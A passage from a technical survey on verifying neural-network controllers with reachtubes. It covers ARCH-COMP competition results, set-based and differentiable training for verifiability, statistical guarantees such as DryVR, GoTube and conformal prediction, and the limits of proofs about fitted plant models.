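| Benchmark | Initial set only: time (seconds) | Initial set only: final volume | With intermediate states: time (seconds) | With intermediate states: final volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
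| Attitude Control | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

The final sets were smaller in volume by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 and took 15 to 25 percent longer to compute. The systems have four and six state variables, so the sides of the sets were on average only about 8 percent shorter.

CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how much it would improve the bound, and it never split a neuron on any of the benchmarks. The benchmark controllers are small, and most of the error came from the plant. Splitting neurons should matter more for large controllers, so Akinwande and colleagues also tried an emergency-braking system whose convolutional network takes simulated camera images as input. An earlier analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues resolved 1,116 of these, but a braking-distance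 calculation that does not analyse the network was enough for 1,105. The network analysis settled only the other 11, again without splitting a neuron, and 2,752 cells remained inconclusive.

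## 2019 to 2026: what the tools have verified, and the effect of training

Most of the comparisons so far come from developers of one of the tools, who know their own tool's settings best. The yearly competition ARCH-COMP compares tools more fairly, because each team runs its own tool on a shared set of problems and the teams publish the results together. Its category for neural-network controllers began in 2019. According to *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), three tools attempted five problems that year.

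| Edition | Tools | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | 5 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

None of the three original tools took part in 2026.

### How the competition works

In the early editions of ARCH-COMP, each team measured its running times on its own computer. The fifth edition, described by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, introduced shared hardware. Each team now submits a Docker image, which contains the tool and all the software it needs, and a server runs it automatically. The code and results are public, so anyone can repeat the runs.

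The organizers do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the choice of benchmarks required compromises, which may favour some tools over others. Running times are also only roughly comparable, even on the same server, because the tools use different programming languages. The server's published specification lists a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory but no graphics processor, which may put CROWN-Reach and immrax at a disadvantage. The teams also tune their settings for each benchmark. For example, JuliaReach's developers choose an error tolerance, two polynomial orders and a way to split the initial set. The published times presumably cover only the final run, not the search for good settings.

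### The 2026 results

Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so the 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances. The table gives each tool's result and its time in seconds. A dash means the tool has no entry in the published result tables.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
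| TORA, remain in a box | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 | – |
| TORA, reach goal (tanh) | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.04 |
| TORA, reach goal (sigmoid) | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.04 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | proved, 824.7 | – |
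| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | unknown, 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95.0 | – | unknown, 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | – |
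| Navigation, robust | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 32.6 |
| CartPole | proved for a smaller initial set, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS (8 instances) | 3 proved, 5 falsified, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 falsified, under 0.4 each | 2 proved, 2 falsified, under 0.03 each | – |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 instances, proving 14 and finding violations in 7. No tool proved either of the other two, docking and CartPole, as specified. CORA settled 20 instances, not counting its partial result on CartPole. The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never conflicted. This is some evidence that their implementations are correct, since they use different software to enclose the plant's motion. CORA uses its own reachability algorithms, CROWN-Reach uses Flow*, and JuliaReach uses Taylor model packages written in Julia.

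Some of the proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. In the Unicycle benchmark, a small disturbance acts on the car's acceleration. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes over time. In VerticalCAS, the pilot may often choose among three accelerations each second, but the tools analyse only two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

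On the single pendulum, immrax's result differs from the other tools' because immrax assumes continuous feedback. The angle must drop to 1 radian or less within half a second. Three tools proved that it does under sample-and-hold, but immrax found a trajectory under continuous feedback that starts from the upper corner of the initial set and reaches 1 radian too late.

immrax's result on attitude control is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their table, but their text describes the benchmark as verified. Their closing discussion names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which fits the table. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* has the same mismatch, and its discussion credits immrax with finding counterexamples on both benchmarks. The benchmark description may have added to the confusion, because it gives the aim as showing that the specification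 does not hold, although three tools proved that it does.

### From cruise control to the quadrotor

Cruise control is one of the easiest problems. At the start, the gap between the cars exceeds the required distance by at least about 27, which leaves plenty of room for overapproximation error. All four tools proved the system safe in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, although the plant has six state variables and the horizon spans 50 control periods.

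The quadrotor also has 50 control periods, but it has 12 state variables and a much tighter specification. Its three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to split the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 subsets.

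JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers shrank the range of each of the six uncertain variables to between −0.004 and 0.004, a hundredth of its original width. Covering the original set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of this size. At 9.5 seconds per box, the computation would take about 300,000 years. JuliaReach may be able to handle somewhat larger boxes, but splitting the original set is unlikely to be enough on its own.

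The tools also needed different amounts of splitting for the ReLU controller for TORA. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 12 parts and JuliaReach into 240. JuliaReach analysed its parts one after another, which largely explains why it took over 20 times as long as CROWN-Reach.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach again needed splitting on the "less robust" double pendulum. This time JuliaReach used fewer subsets (72, against 225 for CROWN-Reach), but it took almost 14 minutes, while CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds. CORA returned "unknown".

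### Spacecraft docking and CartPole

Spacecraft docking is still unsolved, although its plant is linear and has only four state variables. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons each. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance from the target. This can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's tube grows uncontrollably, and the tube does not depend on the specification.

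JuliaReach's result suggests that the thin safety margin matters. The original initial set comes within 0.01 of the speed limit. JuliaReach's developers obtained a proof after halving the range of both initial velocity components from ±0.28 to ±0.14, which reduces the highest initial speed to about 0.198. The limit is never below 0.2.

In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole upright by moving back and forth. From 8 to 10 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller runs every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to pass a set of states through the network 500 times, compared with 10 to 50 times for the other benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the analysis more conservative, since errors can accumulate with each pass.

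CORA proved the CartPole specification only after its developers cut each initial radius to 40 percent of its original value. The smaller set has about 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of the original volume. Covering the whole initial set would take 81 (3⁴) boxes of this size. If each took as long as the first, the total would be about five hours, which is feasible. However, Sasaki and colleagues report no such run, and boxes away from the centre may be harder to verify.

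These differences seem to depend at least as much on the width of the initial set, the safety margin and the number of control periods as on the number of neurons. The Unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, almost as many as the docking controller, but three tools verified it in about 10 seconds or less. The Unicycle's initial set is tiny, at most 0.05 wide in each direction.

### Proving that a system is unsafe

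The airplane benchmark has 12 state variables, like the quadrotor, but three tools took less than 7 seconds to show that its controller violates the specification. They were this fast because one violating trajectory is enough to prove it.

The aircraft's velocity components and orientation angles start anywhere from 0 to 1, and its position and rotation rates start at zero. For 2 seconds, the sideways position and the three angles must stay between −1 and 1. When JuliaReach starts from the single state in which every uncertain variable is at its maximum of 1, the sideways position leaves the allowed range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

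JuliaReach encloses this trajectory in a tube, so rounding and integration errors cannot produce a false violation. The tube is very thin because it starts from a point. The tools can stop as soon as the whole tube has left the allowed range, without considering the other initial states.

In the 2025 competition, NNV computed the tube from a small region of starting states instead of a single one. If the whole tube leaves the allowed range, every starting state in the region leads to a violation.

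The "more robust" double pendulum fails in a similar way. Starting with both angles and both angular velocities at 1.3, it breaks its specification within 18 control periods of 0.02 seconds each. Its controller must keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one is allowed the wider range from −1.7 to 2, so this failure does not show that the "less robust" controller is better.

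### Violations that no controller could prevent

A violation can occur even when the neural network makes no mistake. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation after each of the first ten seconds.

The highest upward acceleration that any advisory allows is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose that the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and uses this acceleration immediately. After two seconds, it has lost

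2 × 25.5 − ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 29.5 feet,

so the separation is only 99.5 feet. At 28.5 feet per second, it is about 93.5 feet. No advisory could have prevented either violation. These two descent rates account for four of the five falsified instances.

In the fifth case, the aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second and the pilot chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. If the advisory tells the pilot to stop descending, the weakest acceleration it allows is a quarter of gravity, which reduces the separation to about 98 feet after three seconds. The middle acceleration keeps the separation above 102 feet, which agrees with the proof for that strategy.

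The specification that these violations break is also stricter than avoiding a collision requires. The aircraft do not lose horizontal separation until 25 seconds after the start, so they are not close to colliding during the first ten seconds.

### Little change since 2024

The tools improved quickly at first. In 2023, two of the three tools verified more instances than the year before. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reported further progress and speed-ups of up to a factor of ten. That edition also added two benchmarks and changed the specifications of three others, so its results are not fully comparable with those of 2023. Since then, the single pendulum problem has become slightly easier, because its initial angle now goes up to 1.175 instead of 1.2.

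Since 2024, the benchmarks have stayed the same and progress has slowed. In 2025, the only new result from a returning tool was one more proof by CORA. In 2026, all four tools gave the same verdicts as the year before.

The main improvement in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote much of their Taylor model software, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old version:

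| Benchmark | JuliaReach in 2025 (seconds) | JuliaReach in 2026 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, remain in a box | 232.1 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 2,399.2 | 824.7 |
| Unicycle | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust | 5.2 | 7.6 |

The last two rows show that the new version was slower on some problems.

The controllers in the competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs and outputs, taking in 12 state variables and producing six forces and moments. Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures fairly simple and point out that other tools can analyse larger networks in isolation. They recommend larger networks and richer plants for future editions. Two benchmarks in the current set remain unsolved, but neither is difficult mainly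 because of its size.

### Training on sets instead of points

So far, the tools have been applied to fixed controllers, however they were trained. Ordinary training rewards good behaviour at individual states and does not account for how hard the network will be to verify. Two networks can control a plant about equally well even though one responds much more steeply or irregularly to small changes in the state. Lines and low-degree polynomials approximate that network poorly, so its tube is wider.

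One remedy is set-based training, which updates the network's weights using whole sets of inputs. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents the method for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. The method represents the sets as zonotopes and measures an output set's size by the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries, because computing a zonotope's volume takes too long. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to controllers that learn by trial and error.

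Their method builds on a standard algorithm with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. Each training step works as follows:

1. Replace the current state s by a box that contains every state within ε of it in each coordinate.
2. Pass the box through the actor to obtain a zonotope that contains all possible actions.
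3. Apply the action at the centre of this zonotope and record the reward and the next state.
4. Pass sets of states and actions from earlier steps through the critic to enclose its reward estimates.
5. Update both networks to improve their accuracy or reward and to shrink their output sets.

For the critic, the loss to minimize is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d,

where c and d are the centre and the width of its output set, y is the target value, and η sets how much the width matters. Suppose that the output set is [1, 3] and the target is 2.5. The first term pulls the centre up from 2, while the second pulls the ends of the interval towards each other. Different points in the set therefore have different gradients, and a zonotope can represent all of these gradients together. Because of the logarithm, halving the width always reduces the loss by the same amount, whether the set is large or small.

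The actor's update likewise favors higher expected reward and smaller sets. A weight between 0 and 1 splits the size penalty between the set of actions and the critic's estimates for those actions.

Earlier training methods for robust controllers search for the individual perturbations that do the most damage and train against those, so the network may still be vulnerable to perturbations that the search missed. Wendl and colleagues instead train on sets that contain all perturbations up to size ε. They report that different verification tools could verify their controllers for input perturbations up to nine times as large as for controllers from standard reinforcement learning.

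### The navigation benchmark

Sasaki and colleagues include a benchmark that tests the effect of training on verification. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be in a goal region around (0, 0) after 6 seconds. A square obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training.

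| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 subsets | 22.5 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 32.6 s, 225 subsets |
| NNV (2025) | could not verify | 405.3 s, with splitting |

Set-based training made verification about 180 times as fast for CORA and 6 times as fast for CROWN-Reach. The CROWN-Reach figure may understate the benefit, because the tool processes its subsets in parallel and the number of subsets fell by a factor of about 26. JuliaReach and NNV failed without the training and produced a proof with it.

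CORA's advantage may be partly due to its developers also having invented set-based training, which uses zonotopes much as CORA does. The other tools also benefited from the training, so it does more than adapt a network to one verifier. However, the benchmark compares only one pair of networks on one task, and training results can vary considerably from run to run.

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers are safe on this benchmark. The training made the proof easier to find, but it was not necessary for safety in the competition's version, which has no sensor error. In a navigation task with small errors in the measured state, Wendl and colleagues show a standard controller whose trajectories hit the obstacle, while they could verify their own controller.

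### Small actions and small tubes

Penalizing the set of actions is an indirect way to narrow a reachtube, and it can widen the reachtube instead. For example, if the earlier toy plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) has a controller u = −wx with adjustable strength w, the next state is (1 − 0.5w)x.

| Strength w | Half-width of the action set for x in [−1, 1] | True growth factor per step | Growth factor with interval arithmetic |
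|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Reducing w always shrinks the set of actions. With interval arithmetic, which loses the relation between state and control, this also narrows the tube. But the controller gets worse because it corrects errors more slowly, and at w = 0 it does nothing. A tool that preserves the relation between state and control would compute a wider tube for the weaker controller.

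The reward has to counteract this tendency. In a real network, the penalty can also remove steep responses that do little for control, which makes the network easier to approximate without weakening it. The size of each effect depends on the task and the penalty's weight.

### Putting the tube into the loss

A more direct method is to compute the reachtube during training and penalize its width. The training algorithm must then compute how a small change in each network weight would change the tube, so every operation in the reachability computation has to be differentiable. In the toy example, penalizing the width of an exact tube would push w towards 2, where every trajectory reaches zero in one step.

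Keyi Shen and Glen Chou present such a method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their tool, DiffReach, encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models and the network with linear bounds. Ordinary Taylor models can have a varying number of terms, which suits neither graphics processors nor automatic differentiation. DiffReach therefore gives every Taylor model the same fixed form,

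c + Az + Bτz + I,

where z contains the initial state and time, τ is the time within the current step, c is a vector, A and B are matrices, and I is the error interval. This keeps only a few of the possible quadratic terms, so the tube may be looser, but storage grows only with the square of the number of state variables.

To train a network, Shen and Chou add up the widths of the tube over all state variables and time steps. If V is this sum, the loss is

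prediction or tracking error + λ ln(1 + V),

averaged over many trajectories. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and a narrow tube. The logarithm keeps the enormous tubes that can occur early in training from dominating the loss. Shen and Chou also begin with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually, because long tubes from an untrained network would be too large to give a useful gradient.

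DiffReach is fast enough to run inside a training loop. It computed a tube in 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables, and in 0.20 seconds over 100 time steps for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. In the six-quadrotor case, the tube's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled trajectories. That system has far more state variables than any competition benchmark, but the experiment measured the size of the tube and did not prove a safety specification. The initial uncertainty was also small, at 0.05 in the positions and velocities.

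The same gradients can also tighten a tube after training. In one test, 20 gradient steps reduced its volume from 91.9 to 18.2, and the running time rose from 2 to 108 milliseconds. Splitting the initial set into eight parts instead reduced the volume to 27.6 in 5 milliseconds.

Long horizons are still difficult. For the quadrotor controller, the median tube volume was 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set over the normal horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude the 42 percent of trajectories whose tubes became infinitely large. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced this share to 24 percent and the ratio over the longest horizon to 6.2.

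### The cost in control performance

Training for a narrow tube adds a second objective, so the network may perform worse at its main task. The competition cannot measure this effect, because it records only whether the robot avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal, not how efficiently it does so.

Shen and Chou provide more direct evidence. They trained networks with and without the tube penalty for two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and flying a quadrotor, and compared them on 1,000 random initial sets. The penalty made the tubes much tighter, and Shen and Chou describe the loss in prediction and tracking performance as slight.

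They also used the networks in a planner that repeatedly chooses the robot's next actions. With little or no disturbance, all versions succeeded about equally often. Under large disturbances, the version that used the tube penalty in training and tubes in planning had the highest success rate. The version that used neither became much less reliable, especially on the quadrotor. A small loss under normal conditions may therefore be worthwhile if the robot must handle strong disturbances.

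Wendl and colleagues also report that their method increased the reward a verifier could guarantee for every perturbation within the given bounds. This guarantee depends on both the controller's behaviour and the tightness of the verifier's sets, so some of the improvement may come from easier verification rather than better control.

Evidence is still limited on how much performance controllers lose when they are trained to be easier to verify. Both groups tested their own methods, Shen and Chou's comparison covers only two tasks, and the result depends on how heavily the training loss penalizes large sets. Training controllers with several penalty weights and publishing the average reward and verification time for each would show how much performance drops for a given improvement in verifiability.

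## 2017 to 2026: reachtubes with statistical guarantees

A sound tube requires equations for the plant, and engineers often have none that a reachability tool can use. Their only model may be a simulator that mixes differential equations with lookup tables and compiled code. For other plants, the equations are usable, but there are too many state variables or the horizon is too long for a sound enclosure to stay tight. In both cases, engineers can still run the system many times and draw statistical conclusions.

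The simplest statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure without computing a reachtube. It comes from simulating the system from randomly drawn starting states and checking each run for violations. If a run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all avoid violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000 this is just under 5%, so 3,000 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the plant or the network. However, as with any finite set of simulations, the runs do not rule out any particular failure.

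Runs without a violation also give evidence only about the specification that the engineers chose in advance. A tube that contains 99.9% of trajectories bounds the failure probability at 0.1% for every unsafe set it does not touch, including sets chosen later.

### DryVR: learning how fast trajectories diverge

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) verifies systems that combine a black-box simulator with a known schedule of mode switches. For a car overtaking another, the schedule lists when the car may speed up, change lanes and return, and the simulator supplies its motion within each mode. Like C2E2, the DryVR tool widens simulated trajectories into a tube with a discrepancy function, which bounds how far two trajectories can drift apart. DryVR learns this function from simulations, whereas C2E2 derives it from the plant's equations.

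DryVR looks for constants K and γ such that two trajectories are never further apart at time t than Ke^(γt) times their initial distance. Taking logarithms gives

ln(distance at time t / initial distance) ≤ γt + ln K.

Every pair of simulations therefore yields one point in a plane for each time t. If two trajectories start 0.1 apart and are 0.2 apart after one second, the point is (1, 0.69). A valid discrepancy function is a straight line that lies above all such points, and a linear program finds the line with the lowest value at the end of the time interval.

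The line may still fail for trajectories outside the sample. According to Fan and colleagues, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) independent points are enough for the line to fail on less than a fraction ε of all points, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this again gives about 3,000. Their proof has a gap because it treats the line as fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the line to the samples. For a line, which has two adjustable parameters, the standard theorem for linear programs with sampled constraints requires about 4,740 points for the same guarantee.

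In practice, Fan and colleagues used only 10 to 20 simulations per mode. Twenty simulations form 190 pairs with at least 100 time points each, but these points are far from independent. Their test on 1,000 fresh simulations is better evidence. Bounds learned from more than 20 simulations held at over 99.9% of the points in that test.

DryVR's safety proof is sound if the learned discrepancy function is correct. On a laptop, the tool took less than four minutes for each of its automotive benchmarks, including an engine controller that must keep the air-fuel ratio within a narrow range. The procedure would be the same for a black box that contains a neural network.

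### GoTube: covering the initial ball with caps

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, replace the interval arithmetic of earlier Lagrangian reachtubes with sampling. The initial set is a ball, and so is the enclosure at each later time. The simulated trajectory from the centre of the initial ball supplies the centres of the later balls, so GoTube only has to find their radii. The trajectory that strays furthest from the centre starts on the ball's surface, and GoTube samples its starting states there. At each time step, it proceeds as follows:

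1. Simulate the centre and all samples up to this time, and let m be the largest distance d between a sample's trajectory and the central one.
2. Propose the radius μm, where μ is a tightness factor such as 1.1.
3. For each sample, compute the factor λ by which the motion stretches small displacements. From all the samples, estimate a bound Δ on how fast this factor changes from one starting state to another.
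4. Draw a cap on the surface around each sample, with a radius r that solves λr + Δr² = μm − d.
5. Compute the probability that the caps contain the worst starting state. If it is too low, add samples and repeat.

If Δ is large enough, the equation in step 4 ensures that no trajectory from the cap leaves the proposed ball. For example, let m = 2 and μ = 1.1, so the proposed radius is 2.2. A sample with d = 1.8, λ = 3 and Δ = 10 gets a cap of radius 0.1, because moving the start by 0.1 adds at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the distance.

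The caps have to cover most of the surface, which becomes difficult in high dimensions. If each cap's radius is half that of the initial ball, GoTube needs about 17 random samples in two dimensions and about 67,000 in twelve for a 95% chance that some cap contains a given point on the surface. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the dimension. It grows only linearly with the horizon, because GoTube never passes an enclosing set from one step to the next, so there is no wrapping effect.

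At ARCH-COMP 2024, GoTube verified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, over its full 5-second horizon at 90% confidence. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this took 7.9 seconds, compared with 215 for CORA and 3,465 for CROWN-Reach. GoTube also verified CartPole from the full initial set in 40 seconds, which no sound tool has managed. It verified spacecraft docking only after its developers halved the radius of the initial set.

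Apart from the 90% figure, these results are weaker than the sound ones in two ways. GoTube computed the quadrotor's tube only at discrete time steps, and the confidence in the 2022 algorithm applies to each time step separately. If the confidence is 99% per step, adding up the error probabilities over 50 steps guarantees only 50% confidence for the whole tube. The true confidence is probably higher because the steps share samples.

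A more basic problem is that GoTube estimates Δ from randomly chosen starting states, so the estimate can miss a small region where trajectories separate sharply. The published theorem therefore bounds the largest distance among a finite number of starting states, not among all states in the ball. To cover the whole ball, GoTube would need a bound on Δ from another source, such as interval arithmetic, which it was designed to avoid.

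### Conformal prediction: ranking the errors

Conformal prediction requires no bound on how trajectories diverge. It starts with any method of predicting a trajectory from its starting state and measures how wrong the predictions are on new runs, called calibration runs. The score of a run is the largest distance, at any time step, between the actual and the predicted path. For m calibration runs and an error rate ε, the tube's radius is the score in position

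⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores are in ascending order, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 999 calibration runs and an error rate of 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, the score of a new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 99% probability of being among the lowest 990, in which case it is no larger than the radius. The new trajectory therefore stays within that distance of its predicted path at every time step with a probability of at least 99%.

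The argument does not depend on the plant, the controller or the quality of the predictions. Bad predictions widen the tube but do not invalidate it. The argument assumes only that the 1,000 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs from a single distribution meet this condition.

Using each run's largest error as its only score greatly reduces the number of calibration runs needed. An older approach computes a separate radius for each state variable and time step and adds up the error rates. With 12 state variables and 50 steps, keeping the total failure probability to 1% means each of the 600 radii may fail with a probability of only 1%/600, which takes at least 59,999 calibration runs. A single score per run requires only 99. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi,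 Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) also weights the errors so that one unpredictable variable does not widen the tube in all the others.

The tube described so far surrounds a single predicted path. To cover a whole initial set, Hashemi and colleagues train a neural network to predict trajectories, enclose its outputs over all starting states with a set-based method, and widen the result by the conformal radius. The enclosure is sound, so only the difference between predicted and real trajectories needs a statistical bound.

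Recent work applies these ideas to neural controllers. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned model of the plant to compute conformal sets for each time step, then checks them against the unsafe set. It combines the coverage guarantee with a bound on the probability that a randomly drawn starting state fails this check. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses a score that is zero exactly when a closed-loop trajectory passes a reach-avoid test. With 999 runs and a 1% error rate, the guarantee holds if at least 990 runs pass.

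The 99% is an average over random calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that coverage varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. In the example, about one calibration set in 20 gives a tube with less than 98.4% coverage. Using the 995th smallest score instead guarantees at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) adopts this stricter guarantee because users have only one tube and need to know how far they can trust it.

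### When deployment differs from calibration

If the calibration runs come from a simulator and the new run from a real vehicle, the runs are no longer exchangeable. One way to measure the shift is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Coverage can drop by at most τ, so a tool can compensate by calibrating for a coverage of 1 − ε + τ. If τ is 0.3%, the radius in the example becomes the 993rd smallest score.

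Hashemi and colleagues note that this correction cannot produce a tube when τ is at least ε, because the shift alone could then use up the entire error rate. At an error rate of 1%, even a small change can be too large. If a starting position is uniform on [0, 1] during calibration and on [0.02, 1.02] in deployment, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2%. The guarantee depends only on the shift in the scores, which may be smaller, but someone has to justify a bound on it.

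Changing the controller can also cause a distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that update their safety margins after calibration. The new margins change how the agents move, which may invalidate the original guarantee, so the method adds a correction for the shift. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a new controller changes which states the system visits but not the distribution of prediction errors at a given state. It divides the state space into regions and bounds the remaining shift in each.

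### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reachtube | every trajectory from every starting state | the plant's equations and disturbance bounds are correct |
| DryVR | every trajectory | the discrepancy function learned from samples is correct |
| GoTube | the sampled problem at each time step, with the stated confidence | the samples reveal how sharply trajectories separate |
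| Conformal tube | a new random trajectory, with the stated probability | the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs |
| 3,000 clean runs | a failure probability below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | future runs come from the same distribution as the tested ones |

The main argument for statistical tubes is that they work where sound tubes do not. A conformal tube needs 999 calibration runs regardless of how many state variables the plant has, and its radius is valid even if the plant's equations are unknown. Runs from the real system include friction, delays and sensor noise that a model may leave out. Conformal methods can also handle unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed noise, for which a sound tube would have to be infinitely wide.

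Objections to statistical guarantees concern rare failures and starting states that are not random. A failure probability just below 0.1% still allows almost 1,000 failures in a million runs, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. In a closed loop without random disturbances, a bad starting state leads to failure every time, so a 99% average over all starting states does not make that state safe.

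An adversary can exploit rare failures that a statistical guarantee allows. Suppose six state variables have uncertain starting values, and the controller fails only if all six lie in the top tenth of their ranges. A uniformly random start has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in this corner, so 3,000 runs would miss it 99.7% of the time. But an adversary who can choose the start could use it in every encounter. A sound tube covers the whole initial set, including this corner.

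More samples help only if the samples can reach the dangerous states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes between covering most of the probability and covering the reachable set. A tube may contain 99.9% of trajectories while the rest end up far outside it. High coverage implies that the computed set is close to the true set only under further conditions on the set's shape, the dynamics and the density of the samples, which are difficult to check for a black box.

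## What a verified reachtube does not guarantee

A sound reachtube contains every trajectory of a mathematical model. A real vehicle is guaranteed to stay inside the tube only if its motion, timing, arithmetic and sensors match the proof's assumptions. The proof does not cover anything after the horizon. Engineers can often allow for a mismatch by bounding it and including the bound in the computation, which makes the tube wider.

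### Errors in the plant model

Engineers often get the plant's equations by fitting a model to measured data. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof about such a model supports no sound claim about the plant, because the model does not overapproximate it. The plant's real trajectories can therefore leave a reachtube computed from the model.

To make the proof valid, the tool needs a bound D on the difference between the model and the plant, which it adds as a disturbance. Suppose the toy loop x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) with u = −x is a fitted model, and the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most D. A tube of half-width a then has half-width 0.5a + D one step later. If the half-width starts at 1 and D = 0.1, it shrinks to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2. With D = 0.2 it approaches 0.4, so the tool can no longer prove that the state enters the goal [−0.3, 0.3].

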